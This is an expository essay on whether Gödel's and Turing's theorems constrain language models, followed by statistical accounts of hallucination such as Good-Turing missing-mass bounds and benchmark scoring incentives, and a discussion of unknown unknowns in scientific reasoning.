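Many papers apply Gödel's theorems to language models without checking whether a model has axioms and rules of proof. Gödel's theorems require both, unlike Turing's theorem, which can apply to a program that has neither. The usual reply is that a language model has no axioms or rules of proof. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token, a process that can be described without reference to axioms, proofs or contradictions.

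The reply is mostly right about Gödel's theorems, but the usual reason given for it, that a learned model looks different from a formal system, is not enough. One can build something close to a formal system out of a model's answers.

### Checking the conditions

The first condition is that the system has theorems, which are the statements it proves from its axioms. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, describes a neural network that returns 1 for pictures of cats and 0 for pictures of dogs. The network computes a function but has no theorems, because the numbers it returns aren't statements derived from axioms.

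A language model at least produces sentences, but we still have to decide which of them count as its theorems. We can't count everything it might output, because standard models give every token a probability above zero, so any sentence could appear, and so could its negation. A more sensible method is to ask the model whether each statement is true and count those for which its most probable answer is yes. We call these the accepted statements.

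The next condition is that the set is closed under proof, meaning it contains everything that follows from its members. A model can accept A and "if A, then B" but still reject B, because training fits the model to data and doesn't enforce the rules of logic. Its answers can also go beyond what follows from its training data. When a reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog asked in 2011 whether Gödel's theorem rules out a consistent philosophy of data analysis, one commenter replied that statistics is not limited to deduction and would be useless for learning about the world if it were.

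Consistency is the hardest condition to meet. Garrido-Merchán and Puente checked 250 facts extracted from language models and found 99.2% of them correct. That is a good score for a model, but a formal system cannot be mostly consistent, because a single contradiction lets it prove every statement.

The last condition is arithmetic. A model can easily write down arithmetical statements, but the first theorem needs a system at least as strong as Robinson arithmetic (Q), a weak theory that proves every correct sum and product of particular numbers. A model that gets a single long multiplication wrong falls short of this. A model also can't read numbers too long for its context window, the most text it can take in at once.

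No model's set of accepted statements can be consistent, be closed under proof and contain Q all at once. A model answers each question after a limited amount of computation, so a program can determine whether the model accepts a given statement by querying it. But if a set of statements has all three properties, no program can determine in every case whether a statement belongs to it.

We can repair this by adding to the accepted statements everything that follows from them. The enlarged set is closed under proof, and a program can list its members. It also contains Q if the model accepts Q's seven axioms, which a capable model probably does. If the accepted statements contradict one another, the enlarged set contains every statement and Gödel's theorems don't apply to it. If they are consistent, some truth of arithmetic doesn't follow from what the model accepts.

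Suppose a model must answer yes or no to every statement of arithmetic, however long, and we treat each "no" as accepting the negation. The statements it accepts, together with everything they imply, then form a complete set. By Gödel's first theorem in Rosser's form, a complete set that contains Q and that a program can list must be inconsistent. So if the model accepts Q's axioms, its answers together imply a contradiction. A model that sometimes replies "I don't know" can avoid this, but the questions it leaves open are then known unknowns.

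### Three ways of using Gödel

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* makes none of these checks. It calls language models "complex formal systems" and applies Gödel's second theorem to them. It concludes that a model can't verify the consistency of its own output and that logical inconsistencies are therefore unavoidable.

The survey's own account of language models undermines this argument. It defines a model as consistent if all its responses are correct, which is a definition of accuracy. It also lists self-contradiction as one of the three main kinds of hallucination. In its example, a model asked for Joe Biden's achievements as US president introduces his record in office but then describes tariffs from Donald Trump's term. If models contradict themselves like this, Gödel's second theorem doesn't apply to them, because it covers only consistent systems.

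Even if the theorem did apply, it wouldn't show that models must be inconsistent, which is in effect what the survey uses it to argue. The theorem is about consistent systems such as Peano arithmetic, which can't prove its own consistency but is still consistent, as Gentzen proved from outside the system. Checking one answer for contradictions is also a much smaller task than proving that no answer will ever contain one.

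The survey uses the first theorem in a similar way. It argues that some of the statements a language model generates will always be unverifiable because the transformer, the usual design for such models, has great expressive power. But a network's expressive power is the range of functions it can compute, which is different from the ability to prove facts of arithmetic. Also, Gödel's sentence is one that a system fails to prove, so its existence doesn't make the statements the system does produce any less verifiable.

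Buono is more careful, at least at first. In an appendix to his September 2026 draft, he tries to show that a language model meets the conditions of his version of Gödel's theorem. He treats each token as a symbol and gives the model a separate rule for each text it can read, which adds the most probable next token. The result is a very large lookup table. Its rules have no variables, so each applies to exactly one text.

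Buono then identifies two conditions that a model may not meet. The first is consistency. Different prompts can lead the same model to contradict itself, so he claims consistency only within a single run, where the model's output is fully determined. Even that claim is too strong, because a program with fully determined output can print a statement and then its negation, and the example of Biden's supposed tariffs is a contradiction within a single response. The second condition is that the system must be able to describe its own rules, but a model's rules are spread over billions of numerical weights. Buono thinks practical models probably fail this condition, in which case his theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

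Later in the appendix he nevertheless calls the limit on language models a direct corollary of his theorem. His argument relies partly on adding a second program, such as a proof checker, which may supply the expressive power that the model lacks. He also argues that if the model and the checker are each consistent, and the interface between them introduces no contradiction, the combination is consistent. That isn't true in general, since one consistent system may prove a statement and another its negation.

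Michal Karpowicz's *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* avoids these difficulties because it does not rely on Gödel. Karpowicz describes the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each holding some of the knowledge needed for an answer. His first theorem covers the case where the parts compete over a fact that they all hold. He proves that no way of combining their reports can then at once be truthful, add no unearned confidence, keep every relevant part involved and give the best available answer.

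Karpowicz's theorem has its own conditions, and he explains what happens when they don't hold. He mentions Gödel only as "a historical analogy for orientation" and denies that his results follow from Gödel's or have the same scope. He also says that his results concern confidence, not truth. In one example, a tiny network correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox", but its combined prediction fails his test for excess confidence.

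### Turing on machines that make mistakes

The idea that Gödel's theorems restrict only machines that never err is almost as old as the electronic computer. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society, Turing (1947) asked for "fair play" for machines. A machine could sometimes give a wrong answer to a hard question instead of none, as mathematicians do when they try out new techniques. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," he said, but the theorems put no limit on how much intelligence a machine might show if it made no claim to be infallible.

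This was a change of mind for Turing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*. In his 1938 doctoral work, he accepted that mathematicians can see by intuition that some unprovable statements are true. After the war, he thought that mathematicians and computers both follow computable processes when they judge what is true, and will sometimes be wrong. The encyclopedia concludes that Gödel's theorem becomes irrelevant once we allow for mistakes. That goes slightly too far, because the theorem still implies that a model that accepts basic arithmetic and answers every question will contradict itself.

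In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) distinguished two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning occurs when a fault stops a machine from working as designed. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine works as designed but outputs a false statement. An abstract machine can't make the first kind of error, but it can easily make the second, for example by typing "0 = 1" over and over.

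Turing's other example was a machine that draws general conclusions from past cases, and he said we must expect such a machine to be wrong occasionally. This describes a learned model well. A neural network can carry out every multiplication correctly and still output the statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia. People who call a model a formal system because it follows exact rules are confusing its calculations with the statements it outputs. The rules determine how the network calculates its output, but they don't ensure that those statements are consistent, let alone true.

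In the same paper, Turing replied to what he called the mathematical objection, that theorems such as Gödel's show a weakness in machines that human minds don't share. He preferred to discuss his own theorem, because applying Gödel's would first require a way of describing logical systems in terms of machines. His theorem implies that every machine will answer some questions about other machines wrongly or not at all, such as whether a particular machine will ever answer "yes". So Turing didn't think that fallible machines escape the limits entirely, since they can give a wrong answer where a machine less prone to error would give none.

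### The argument that minds surpass machines

The philosopher J.R. Lucas turned the mathematical objection into a detailed argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed it. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* sets out the argument's basic form. It starts with the set of all mathematical statements that I accept, including the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and everything that follows from them. If my mind is equivalent to a computer program, a program can list this set, so by Gödel's theorem the set leaves out some true statement G. But I can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. So I accept G, which means G is in the set. This is a contradiction, so my mind can't be equivalent to a program.

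This argument uses the same kind of set that we built from a model's answers, and has the same weak point. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the set is consistent. To conclude that G is true, I have to know that everything I accept is consistent.

Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. He pointed out that a person given a machine's description can prove that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but the machine can prove that too. To do better, the person would have to prove that the machine is consistent, which is unlikely to be possible if the machine is very complicated.

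Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Lucas's reasoning supports at most the weaker conclusion that a person may be a machine but be unable to find out which one, or unable to prove that its output is sound. The logician Torkel Franzén stressed in his 2005 book on the uses and abuses of Gödel's theorem that people have no general ability to see whether a system of axioms is consistent. We may feel sure that a system like Peano arithmetic is consistent, but Lucas's argument requires us to be right about any system that might describe our minds.

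Schwarz has a different objection, which doesn't depend on whether the mind is a machine. Let K(⌜A⌝) mean "I know A". We can only know what is true, so

$$K(\ulcorner A \urcorner) \rightarrow A$$

holds for every sentence A. The method that produces the liar sentence also produces a sentence G for which Peano arithmetic proves

$$G \leftrightarrow \neg K(\ulcorner G \urcorner).$$

Let G be the statement that I don't know G. Suppose I know G. Then G is true, so I don't know G, a contradiction. So I don't know G, which means G is true. But I have just proved G from premises that I seem to know, so it seems that I do know it. This is the Knower Paradox. According to Schwarz, the easiest way out is to deny that I can always come to know a statement by working through its proof. If that is the right response, we should be wary of Lucas's argument too, because it relies on nearly the same step.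 Schwarz himself thinks, though, that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent, so no serious philosophical argument can rest on them.

Schwarz also offers a version about belief, which seems to show that nobody can consistently believe that their own mathematical beliefs are consistent. In April 2026 a commenter found a gap in it. Someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0 could believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent without believing the complicated arithmetical sentence that encodes their consistency. Schwarz agreed, but he still suspects there is a real paradox.

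Lucas uses Gödel's theorem to separate minds from machines, and *Loki's Dance of Illusions* uses it to show a defect in machines. Both assume that the reasoner is consistent, without proving it. Lucas needs this assumption to show that a person can see that G is true, and the survey needs it for the theorem to apply to the model at all. The assumption is doubtful for people and plainly false for current language models.

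This doesn't make inconsistency an advantage. If a model accepts contradictory statements, at least one of them is false, and the model may assign it high confidence. The reply that a model isn't a formal system removes one argument that the model has unknown unknowns, but the model may still have many.

### A finite network is a very large table

The strongest answer to the reply is that Turing's and Rice's theorems need only computability, and nobody disputes that language models are computable.

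However, both theorems concern infinite families of questions, and Turing stated his for a computer with unlimited storage. A network running on an ordinary computer has a limited context window and a fixed number of weights, each stored with a fixed number of digits. This answers the objection, which some people raise, that a network falls outside the theory of computation because its weights are real numbers with infinitely many digits. As Buono points out, the output would be a choice among a finite list of tokens even if the weights were like that.

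If a model has 100,000 possible tokens and can read 100,000 of them at once, the number of different texts that fill its window is

$$100{,}000^{100{,}000} = 10^{500{,}000}.$$

For each of these texts and each shorter one, we could in principle write down the model's next token, or its probabilities for all tokens. This table would describe the model's behaviour completely. Turing made the same point about the computers of 1950. He noted that a table can describe any machine with finitely many states, and estimated that the machine at Manchester had about 10^50,000 possible states.

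Questions that are undecidable for programs in general become decidable for such a machine. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* claims that no program can determine in advance whether a language model will stop generating text, but a program can do so if the model always chooses the most probable token and reads only the most recent text that fits in its window. If such a model never stops, it must eventually return to a window it has already read, and it then repeats itself forever. A program can therefore run the model and watch for a repeat. Similarly, we could check whether a model ever gives a particular false answer by trying every input, although nobody would ever have time to try 10^500,000 inputs.

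Only finitely many questions about halting fit in a model's context window, so there is a finite lookup table that answers all of them correctly. Turing's theorem therefore doesn't prove that any particular finite network must get one of these questions wrong.

The theorem does limit the methods for producing such networks. For every number n, there is a network that correctly answers every halting question up to n characters long, but no computable training method can produce one for every n. If one could, we could find out whether a given program halts by measuring the length of the question, training a network for that length and running it on the question. This would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

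### Memory and tools

Many language models now work with external files and can write and run programs, so the finite table no longer describes the whole system. Turing explained digital computers by comparing them to a person who calculates by following a book of rules, with an unlimited supply of paper. The book is finite, and at any moment the person has used only finitely many sheets. Similarly, the weights of a model with external storage stay fixed, like the book of rules, while its files can keep growing.

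The rules have to be finite because an infinite set of rules would make the theory trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a machine with an infinite table of instructions could store the answer to every mathematical question. Unlimited paper doesn't make the theory trivial in this way. No real computer has unlimited paper, but the idealisation is still useful because anything a machine does with finite storage is computable, however large the storage.

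Suppose we give a model a code interpreter and tell it to run a program P and reply "finished" when P halts. If the model follows the instruction reliably and has as much time and storage as it needs, it replies if and only if P halts. Predicting whether it will reply is then as hard as the halting problem, so no program can make this prediction correctly for every P. The difficulty comes from the code interpreter, and it would be the same if we replaced the model with a short hand-written program that passed P to the interpreter.

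If the system has an hour to reply, anyone can find out whether it replies by waiting an hour. The proof that no program can predict the system's behaviour doesn't apply when there is such a time limit, although the limit doesn't make the behaviour easy to predict. Anyone who claims that Turing's theorem limits an AI system should therefore say whether they mean the actual system or an idealised one with unlimited resources.

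Tools can also fill gaps in a model's knowledge. A model that wrongly predicts a program will never halt may correct itself after running the program and seeing it stop. If the program keeps running, though, the model may not be able to tell whether it will stop later.

### A model with a proof checker

Even if a learned model is not a formal system, it can be used with a proof checker that relies on one. In many recent computer-checked proofs by AI, a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step, then either certifies the proof or reports that the check failed. The kernel's axioms and rules form a system, F, that has theorems in the strict sense, is closed under proof, and contains far more arithmetic than Gödel's theorems require. If F is consistent, as mathematicians believe, the theorems apply to it in full.

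With this arrangement, the model can be unreliable without making the certified results unreliable, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof. The kernel certifies only statements that follow from the axioms, so the model can't get F's Gödel sentence certified, however good it becomes.

Buono argues that every change to the model's weights creates a new undecidable statement for the combined system. This mixes up two kinds of gap. The statements that F can neither prove nor disprove depend only on F, so retraining the model doesn't change them. Retraining does change which of F's theorems the model finds proofs for. Those gaps come from a limited search, and a better model or a longer search may close them.

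A user may not be able to tell the two kinds apart. When the system fails to prove a statement, the statement may be false, it may be independent of F, or the model may have missed a proof. A proof of the negation or of independence sometimes shows which. But no program can decide in every case whether F proves a given statement, so some failures may remain unexplained. Even then, the user knows the question is open, so it is a known unknown.

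The other way to deal with a Gödel gap is to add an axiom. A model can easily propose "F is consistent", and the extended system then proves F's Gödel sentence. But each new system has a Gödel sentence of its own if it is consistent and a program can check its proofs. In his doctoral work, Turing studied how to build stronger and stronger systems by adding Gödel sentences as new axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to avoid the effects of Gödel's theorem as far as possible, but reached no definitive conclusion.

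The model also has to choose safe axioms, and F is of limited help here. Suppose the model proposes an axiom A. If F is consistent, it can't prove that F together with A is consistent. Any contradiction in F would also be a contradiction in the larger system, so such a proof would let F prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out.

In some cases F can prove a weaker result, that adding A creates no contradiction unless F already had one. Gödel proved this about the continuum hypothesis and ZFC. But F can't prove even this when A is the axiom "F is consistent". If it could, the extended system, which includes that axiom, could prove its own consistency, and by the second theorem it would be inconsistent.

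A computer search can expose some bad axioms, because if A contradicts F, a program that lists F's theorems will eventually find a proof that A is false. If the program has found nothing after a year, there may still be a contradiction with a longer proof. Some false axioms never lead to a contradiction. For example, if F is consistent, we can add the false axiom "F is inconsistent" without creating one, and the kernel will still certify proofs that rely on it. There may be good reasons for a model to use an axiom, and the axiom may be true, but the kernel can check only what follows from it.

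## The case that the binding limits are statistical

A model can't work out the birthday of someone its training data never mention, even with a proof checker, extra axioms and unlimited computing time, because the date doesn't follow from anything it has learned. According to the statistical view, most gaps in learned models likewise come from finite data rather than from logic.

The diagonal proofs show only that a model errs somewhere. Statistical theorems can show roughly how often it errs and on what kinds of question, and they don't rule out reducing the errors with better data.

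### Estimating what the data leave out

Suppose we draw 1,000 facts at random from a source such as newspaper obituaries, and 200 of them appear only once in the sample. The probability that the next draw is a fact we haven't seen is then about 20%. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. This way of estimating it is called the Good-Turing estimate, an idea of Turing's that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

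The estimate works because a draw picked at random from the 1,000 is no different from a fresh draw made after the other 999. The fact in the picked draw is absent from the other 999 only if it occurs exactly once in the 1,000, and the chance of picking such a fact is 200 in 1,000. So a fresh draw also has about a 20% chance of producing a new fact.

The 20% is a share of draws, not of facts. Rare facts can be so numerous that the sample misses most of them, even if they make up only a fifth of what the newspapers print. The estimate works however common or rare each fact is, as long as the draws are independent and come from the same source.

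The estimate gives the size of a gap but does not identify anything in it. The gap as a whole becomes a known unknown, although each missing fact may still answer a question nobody has thought to ask.

### From missing facts to false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a model that predicts text well will fill this gap with false statements. The proof assumes ideal conditions, in which the world never changes and every training document is true and contains at most one fact. Nobody prompts the model, which generates documents like the ones it learned from. The facts are arbitrary details, such as what and where Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday.

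In this proof, Kalai and Vempala define calibration by comparing how often the model generates statements with how often those statements occur in real text. If a calibrated model generates each of a set of statements with a probability of one in a million, their average probability in real text is also one in a million. The usual definition instead compares the model's probabilities with how often its answers are true.

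In outline, the proof has three steps:

1. If 20% of the training facts occur exactly once, facts missing from the data make up about 20% of real text.
2. A calibrated model therefore devotes at least about 20% of its output to statements that aren't in its data. To devote less, it would have to repeat the facts it has seen more often than real text does, which would make it miscalibrated.
3. Among the unseen statements, false ones vastly outnumber true ones, and the model can't tell them apart. So nearly all of that 20% is false.

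The exact result holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a model trained on n documents:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The first term on the right is the Good-Turing estimate, the number of facts that occur exactly once divided by n. The number s describes how rare true statements are, with at most e^(−s) of them for every false one. The last term allows for error in the estimate. At 99% confidence, it is about 0.2 for 1,000 documents, which cancels almost all of our 20%, but only 0.006 for a million documents.

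Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound cannot be raised much. They describe a simple model that memorises the facts in its data. A share of its output, equal to the Good-Turing estimate, consists of unseen statements picked at random. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the estimate.

### Birthdays and arithmetic

The proof's main assumption is that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for statements about what people ate for lunch, but it would fail if Alexa Wilkins ate the same sandwich every day, because a model could learn her habit. Kalai and Vempala also prove a weaker bound for when some unseen statements are moderately more likely to be true than others.

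Arithmetic breaks the assumption completely. A model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 even if it has never seen the two together, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on facts like this. Their theorem covers only facts with no pattern to learn. (The no-free-lunch theorems make a similar assumption about all possible patterns at once.)

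The theorem also does not explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Most real articles are listed in several places, such as their authors' web pages and other articles' bibliographies, so the training data should contain few references that occur only once. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store them all. In that case, a database compiled from the same data would help.

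Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala say that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because developers can reduce it with further training that makes the model less calibrated. The result also leaves open whether a model can detect its own errors. Suppose a model gives each of the 365 possible dates an equal probability of being a stranger's birthday, which accurately reflects its lack of information. If it has to state the birthday, it picks one date, and the reader sees a confident statement that is almost certainly false.

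### Experiments with repeated facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They started with simple models that predict each item in a list from the item before it, and trained each one on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts that occurred only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate could stay below that share without violating the bound because the models also became less calibrated.

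They then trained four older language models, from the T5 and GPT-2 families, on invented biographies. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40%. The repetition made the model overconfident about statements it had seen, so it generated unseen ones less often. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

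In the GPT-2 models, by contrast, repeating examples late in training increased hallucinations, while repeating them early reduced hallucinations by 8–10%. The experiments support the link between one-off facts and hallucination, but making a model less calibrated does not reliably reduce hallucination.

### Statements outside the data

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, explain why a loss of calibration may not be enough. They trace hallucination to the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call its innovation rate. If the data are all true, a model that only repeats them never hallucinates. Now suppose a model does innovate, there are at most K true statements, and U statements are missing from the data. If all the missing statements are equally likely to be true, each is true with a probability of at most K/U. So on average

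$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{innovation rate}\times\left(1-\frac{K}{U}\right).$$

If there are 1,000 true statements and a million statements missing from the training data, then on average at least 99.9% of a model's innovation, the probability it gives to the missing statements, falls on false ones. This formula doesn't include calibration, so losing calibration reduces hallucination only if the model also innovates less. More training data won't help either if the model still gives the same total probability to statements outside that data.

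The argument depends mostly on the assumption about missing statements, which fails in many cases where new statements are useful. For example, a model that adds two numbers it has never seen together is innovating, but its answer may well be right. Das and Srivastava themselves say that feedback on a model's output, such as from a proof checker, may reduce hallucination while the model continues to innovate.

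Their main experiment provides little evidence about factual errors. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation closely tracked hallucination. But the judges, who were the researchers and four language models, decided only whether each output could be a review, not whether it was true.

### Recognising a valid answer

Error has statistical sources besides missing facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that covers several sources at once. They later revised the paper for Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

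The idea is that a model can't reliably generate valid statements if its probabilities don't separate valid statements from errors. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training source and half are errors picked at random. We can use a language model to take this test by counting a statement as valid if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Then

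$$\text{error rate} \ge 2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{V}{E}-\delta,$$

where V is the number of valid statements. Here δ is a weak measure of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of real text that lie above the cut-off. If V/E and δ are small and the model misjudges 10% of the test, at least about 20% of what it generates is wrong.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing an error's probability in the test with its probability in the model's output. Each error appears in the test with probability 1/(2E). If the model misclassifies an error as valid, it generates that error with probability above 1/E, more than twice as high.

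The other kind of misjudgement is a valid statement below the cut-off. Such statements are half as common in the test as in real text. If δ is small, the model must give everything below the cut-off a total probability at least about as high as these statements' frequency in real text. But the valid statements there can receive a total probability of at most V/E from the model, so the rest goes to errors.

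Standard training tends to make δ small. It adjusts the model to give real text as high a probability as possible, and if δ were large, scaling all the probabilities above the cut-off up or down would improve the fit.

For birthdays, the theorem gives a bound based on the Good-Turing estimate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data occur exactly once, a base model, which has only learned to predict text, should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This figure is approximate because the full theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the number of training examples grows, from 12 percentage points for a million examples to half a point for a billion.

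The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that training can't depend on answers missing from the data, so we can imagine drawing those answers at random after training. Unlike a diagonal proof, it works with random answers, which is much closer to how a model comes not to know a stranger's birthday.

The theorem also covers models that are unsuited to their task. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", the model can't choose reliably between "her mind" and "his mind", because "She" is too far back. If half the sentences start with "She" and half with "He", the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much data it has.

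A newer example is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Language models read tokens rather than single letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. Spelling out the word solved a problem that more facts would not have solved.

In the 2025 version, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. They present this as a reply to Xu and colleagues, among others, but the disagreement is partly about words, since Xu and colleagues' definition, taken literally, doesn't allow "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala (2025) says that later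 training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

### Why models go on guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training could remove hallucinations, but that they persist because of the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than an abstention, and it scores better on average whenever it has some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests, and only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

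Their comparison of two OpenAI models shows how misleading accuracy can be. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% wrongly, because it declined to answer the rest. Accuracy alone would rank o4-mini higher, but GPT-5-mini scored slightly better, 21.8% to 20.2%, when both models were instructed to make their best guess.

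Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is right with probability p should answer if its expected score, p − L(1 − p), is above zero, that is, if p is greater than L/(1 + L). If L is 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

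The experiment applied a simple safeguard to four models to see which behaviour different rules reward. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the final answer was "I don't know". The table gives the average score per question.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | With safeguard | Stated penalty of 1 | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
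| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who cares about accuracy would reject it. When Kalai and colleagues deducted a point for each error, the safeguard improved every score. This change came mainly from the penalty itself, because the safeguard also helped when they applied the penalty without telling the models.

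Even without the safeguard, telling the models about the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models held back some answers that would have been wrong, so they had some ability to detect their errors. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

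The experiment shows what scoring rules reward, but not how much they contribute to hallucination. Measuring that would require training similar models under different rules and comparing them. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be, so a model that does well with an open rubric may still guess too much in ordinary use.

### Abstention and search

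Adding plenty of "I don't know" answers to the training text would not solve the problem, because the birthday theorem already allows for such answers and its bound still holds. Suppose 30% of the real replies to questions about someone's birthday are "I don't know". A base model that has never seen the date can copy that proportion and invent a date the other 70% of the time. The text shows how often the writers didn't know a date, but not which dates the model hasn't learned.

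To avoid false answers, a model has to abstain when it lacks the information, and abstaining does not supply the missing fact. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports that when 57 models were asked about invented species of microbe and allowed to answer "NA", the rate of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% to 92% across the models.

A search engine or database can supply facts that were missing from the model's training data, or that were in the data but that the model failed to store. It can't find a birthday that nobody has published. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search fails, accuracy scoring still rewards a guess.

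### When the world differs from the data

All these bounds assume the training data are true. Real text contains mistakes, and models can learn them. A popular misconception may appear thousands of times, so it adds nothing to the Good-Turing estimate, and a model may repeat it with great confidence. Kalai and colleagues mention this source of error but don't include it in their bounds, which they expect to be too low for real data.

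The bounds also assume that future cases come from the same source as the training data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. A model may answer incorrectly if its training text rarely contains questions like this, even if it has seen every relevant fact many times.

Changes in the world are harder to deal with. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 chest X-rays, and every diagnosis in them occurs many times, so the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero. If a new virus arrives next month, the estimate will be wrong, and no number of records from the same period could have shown it.

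The estimate can fail even after the virus arrives, because it counts items that someone has already sorted into categories. If doctors record the new disease as pneumonia, no unfamiliar diagnosis appears in the data, and the missing mass still looks like zero.

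## The case that unknown unknowns are missing possibilities

The X-ray program that chooses among healthy, pneumonia and tuberculosis will misdiagnose every patient with a new virus, because the right answer isn't on its list. Anyone who reasons about the world relies on some description of how it might be, and on one view, the deepest unknown unknowns are all possibilities that this description leaves out. We don't need Gödel or Turing to show that such gaps exist, since there are more lung diseases than the two on the program's list.

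These gaps differ from the ones in the theorems because a formal system can express its Gödel sentence but not prove it, whereas the X-ray program can't express the new disease at all. Longer proofs and faster computers don't help, and neither do probabilities. If the program's probabilities for its three answers add up to 100%, every other disease has a probability of zero. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so somebody has to add the missing disease to the list.

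### Theories that nobody had thought of

The best-known argument that science has gaps of this kind comes from the philosopher Kyle Stanford's 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often support a theory by elimination, ruling out every other explanation they can think of. This works only if the true explanation was among those they considered. Stanford argues from history that it often wasn't. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence of the time supported those theories about as well as their own.

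One of Stanford's main examples is heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that cells throughout the body give off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry the parent's features to the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered the alternative that parent and child resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

Stanford argues that if the best scientists of earlier periods overlooked serious alternatives to their theories, today's scientists are probably overlooking some too. The pessimistic induction, an older argument, is about theories rather than scientists. On that argument, present theories are probably false because most past ones turned out to be false.

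Critics reply that there are far more scientists than in Darwin's time, with better instruments, and that they search more thoroughly. A missing theory may also make little practical difference, since Newton's equations still predict the paths of most planets very accurately. These are good reasons to expect fewer or less harmful gaps, but they don't show that the list of theories is now complete.

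Stanford's argument supports blindness better than the diagonal proofs do, because scientists can't say which theory they are missing. It doesn't support the claim that the gaps are incurable. Somebody later filled every gap in his examples, although historians could hardly find examples of any other kind.

### "Something else"

An obvious remedy is to add "something else" to the list, which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. We can give it a probability, but it is hard to say how likely any piece of evidence would be if it were true. Bayes' rule needs this figure. For a named hypothesis H and evidence E,

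$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E\mid \text{named})\,P(\text{named})+P(E\mid \text{other})\,P(\text{other})},$$

where "named" means that one of the named hypotheses is true and "other" is the catch-all.

Suppose a doctor gives pneumonia a probability of 60%, tuberculosis 30% and something else 10%. The X-ray then shows an odd pattern that occurs in 2% of pneumonia cases and 1% of tuberculosis cases. If the pattern also occurs in 1% of the other cases, pneumonia rises to 75% and something else falls to about 6%. If it occurs in 50% of them, pneumonia falls to about 18% and something else rises to 77%. The doctor can't look up how often the pattern occurs in the other cases, because that depends on diseases nobody has thought of.

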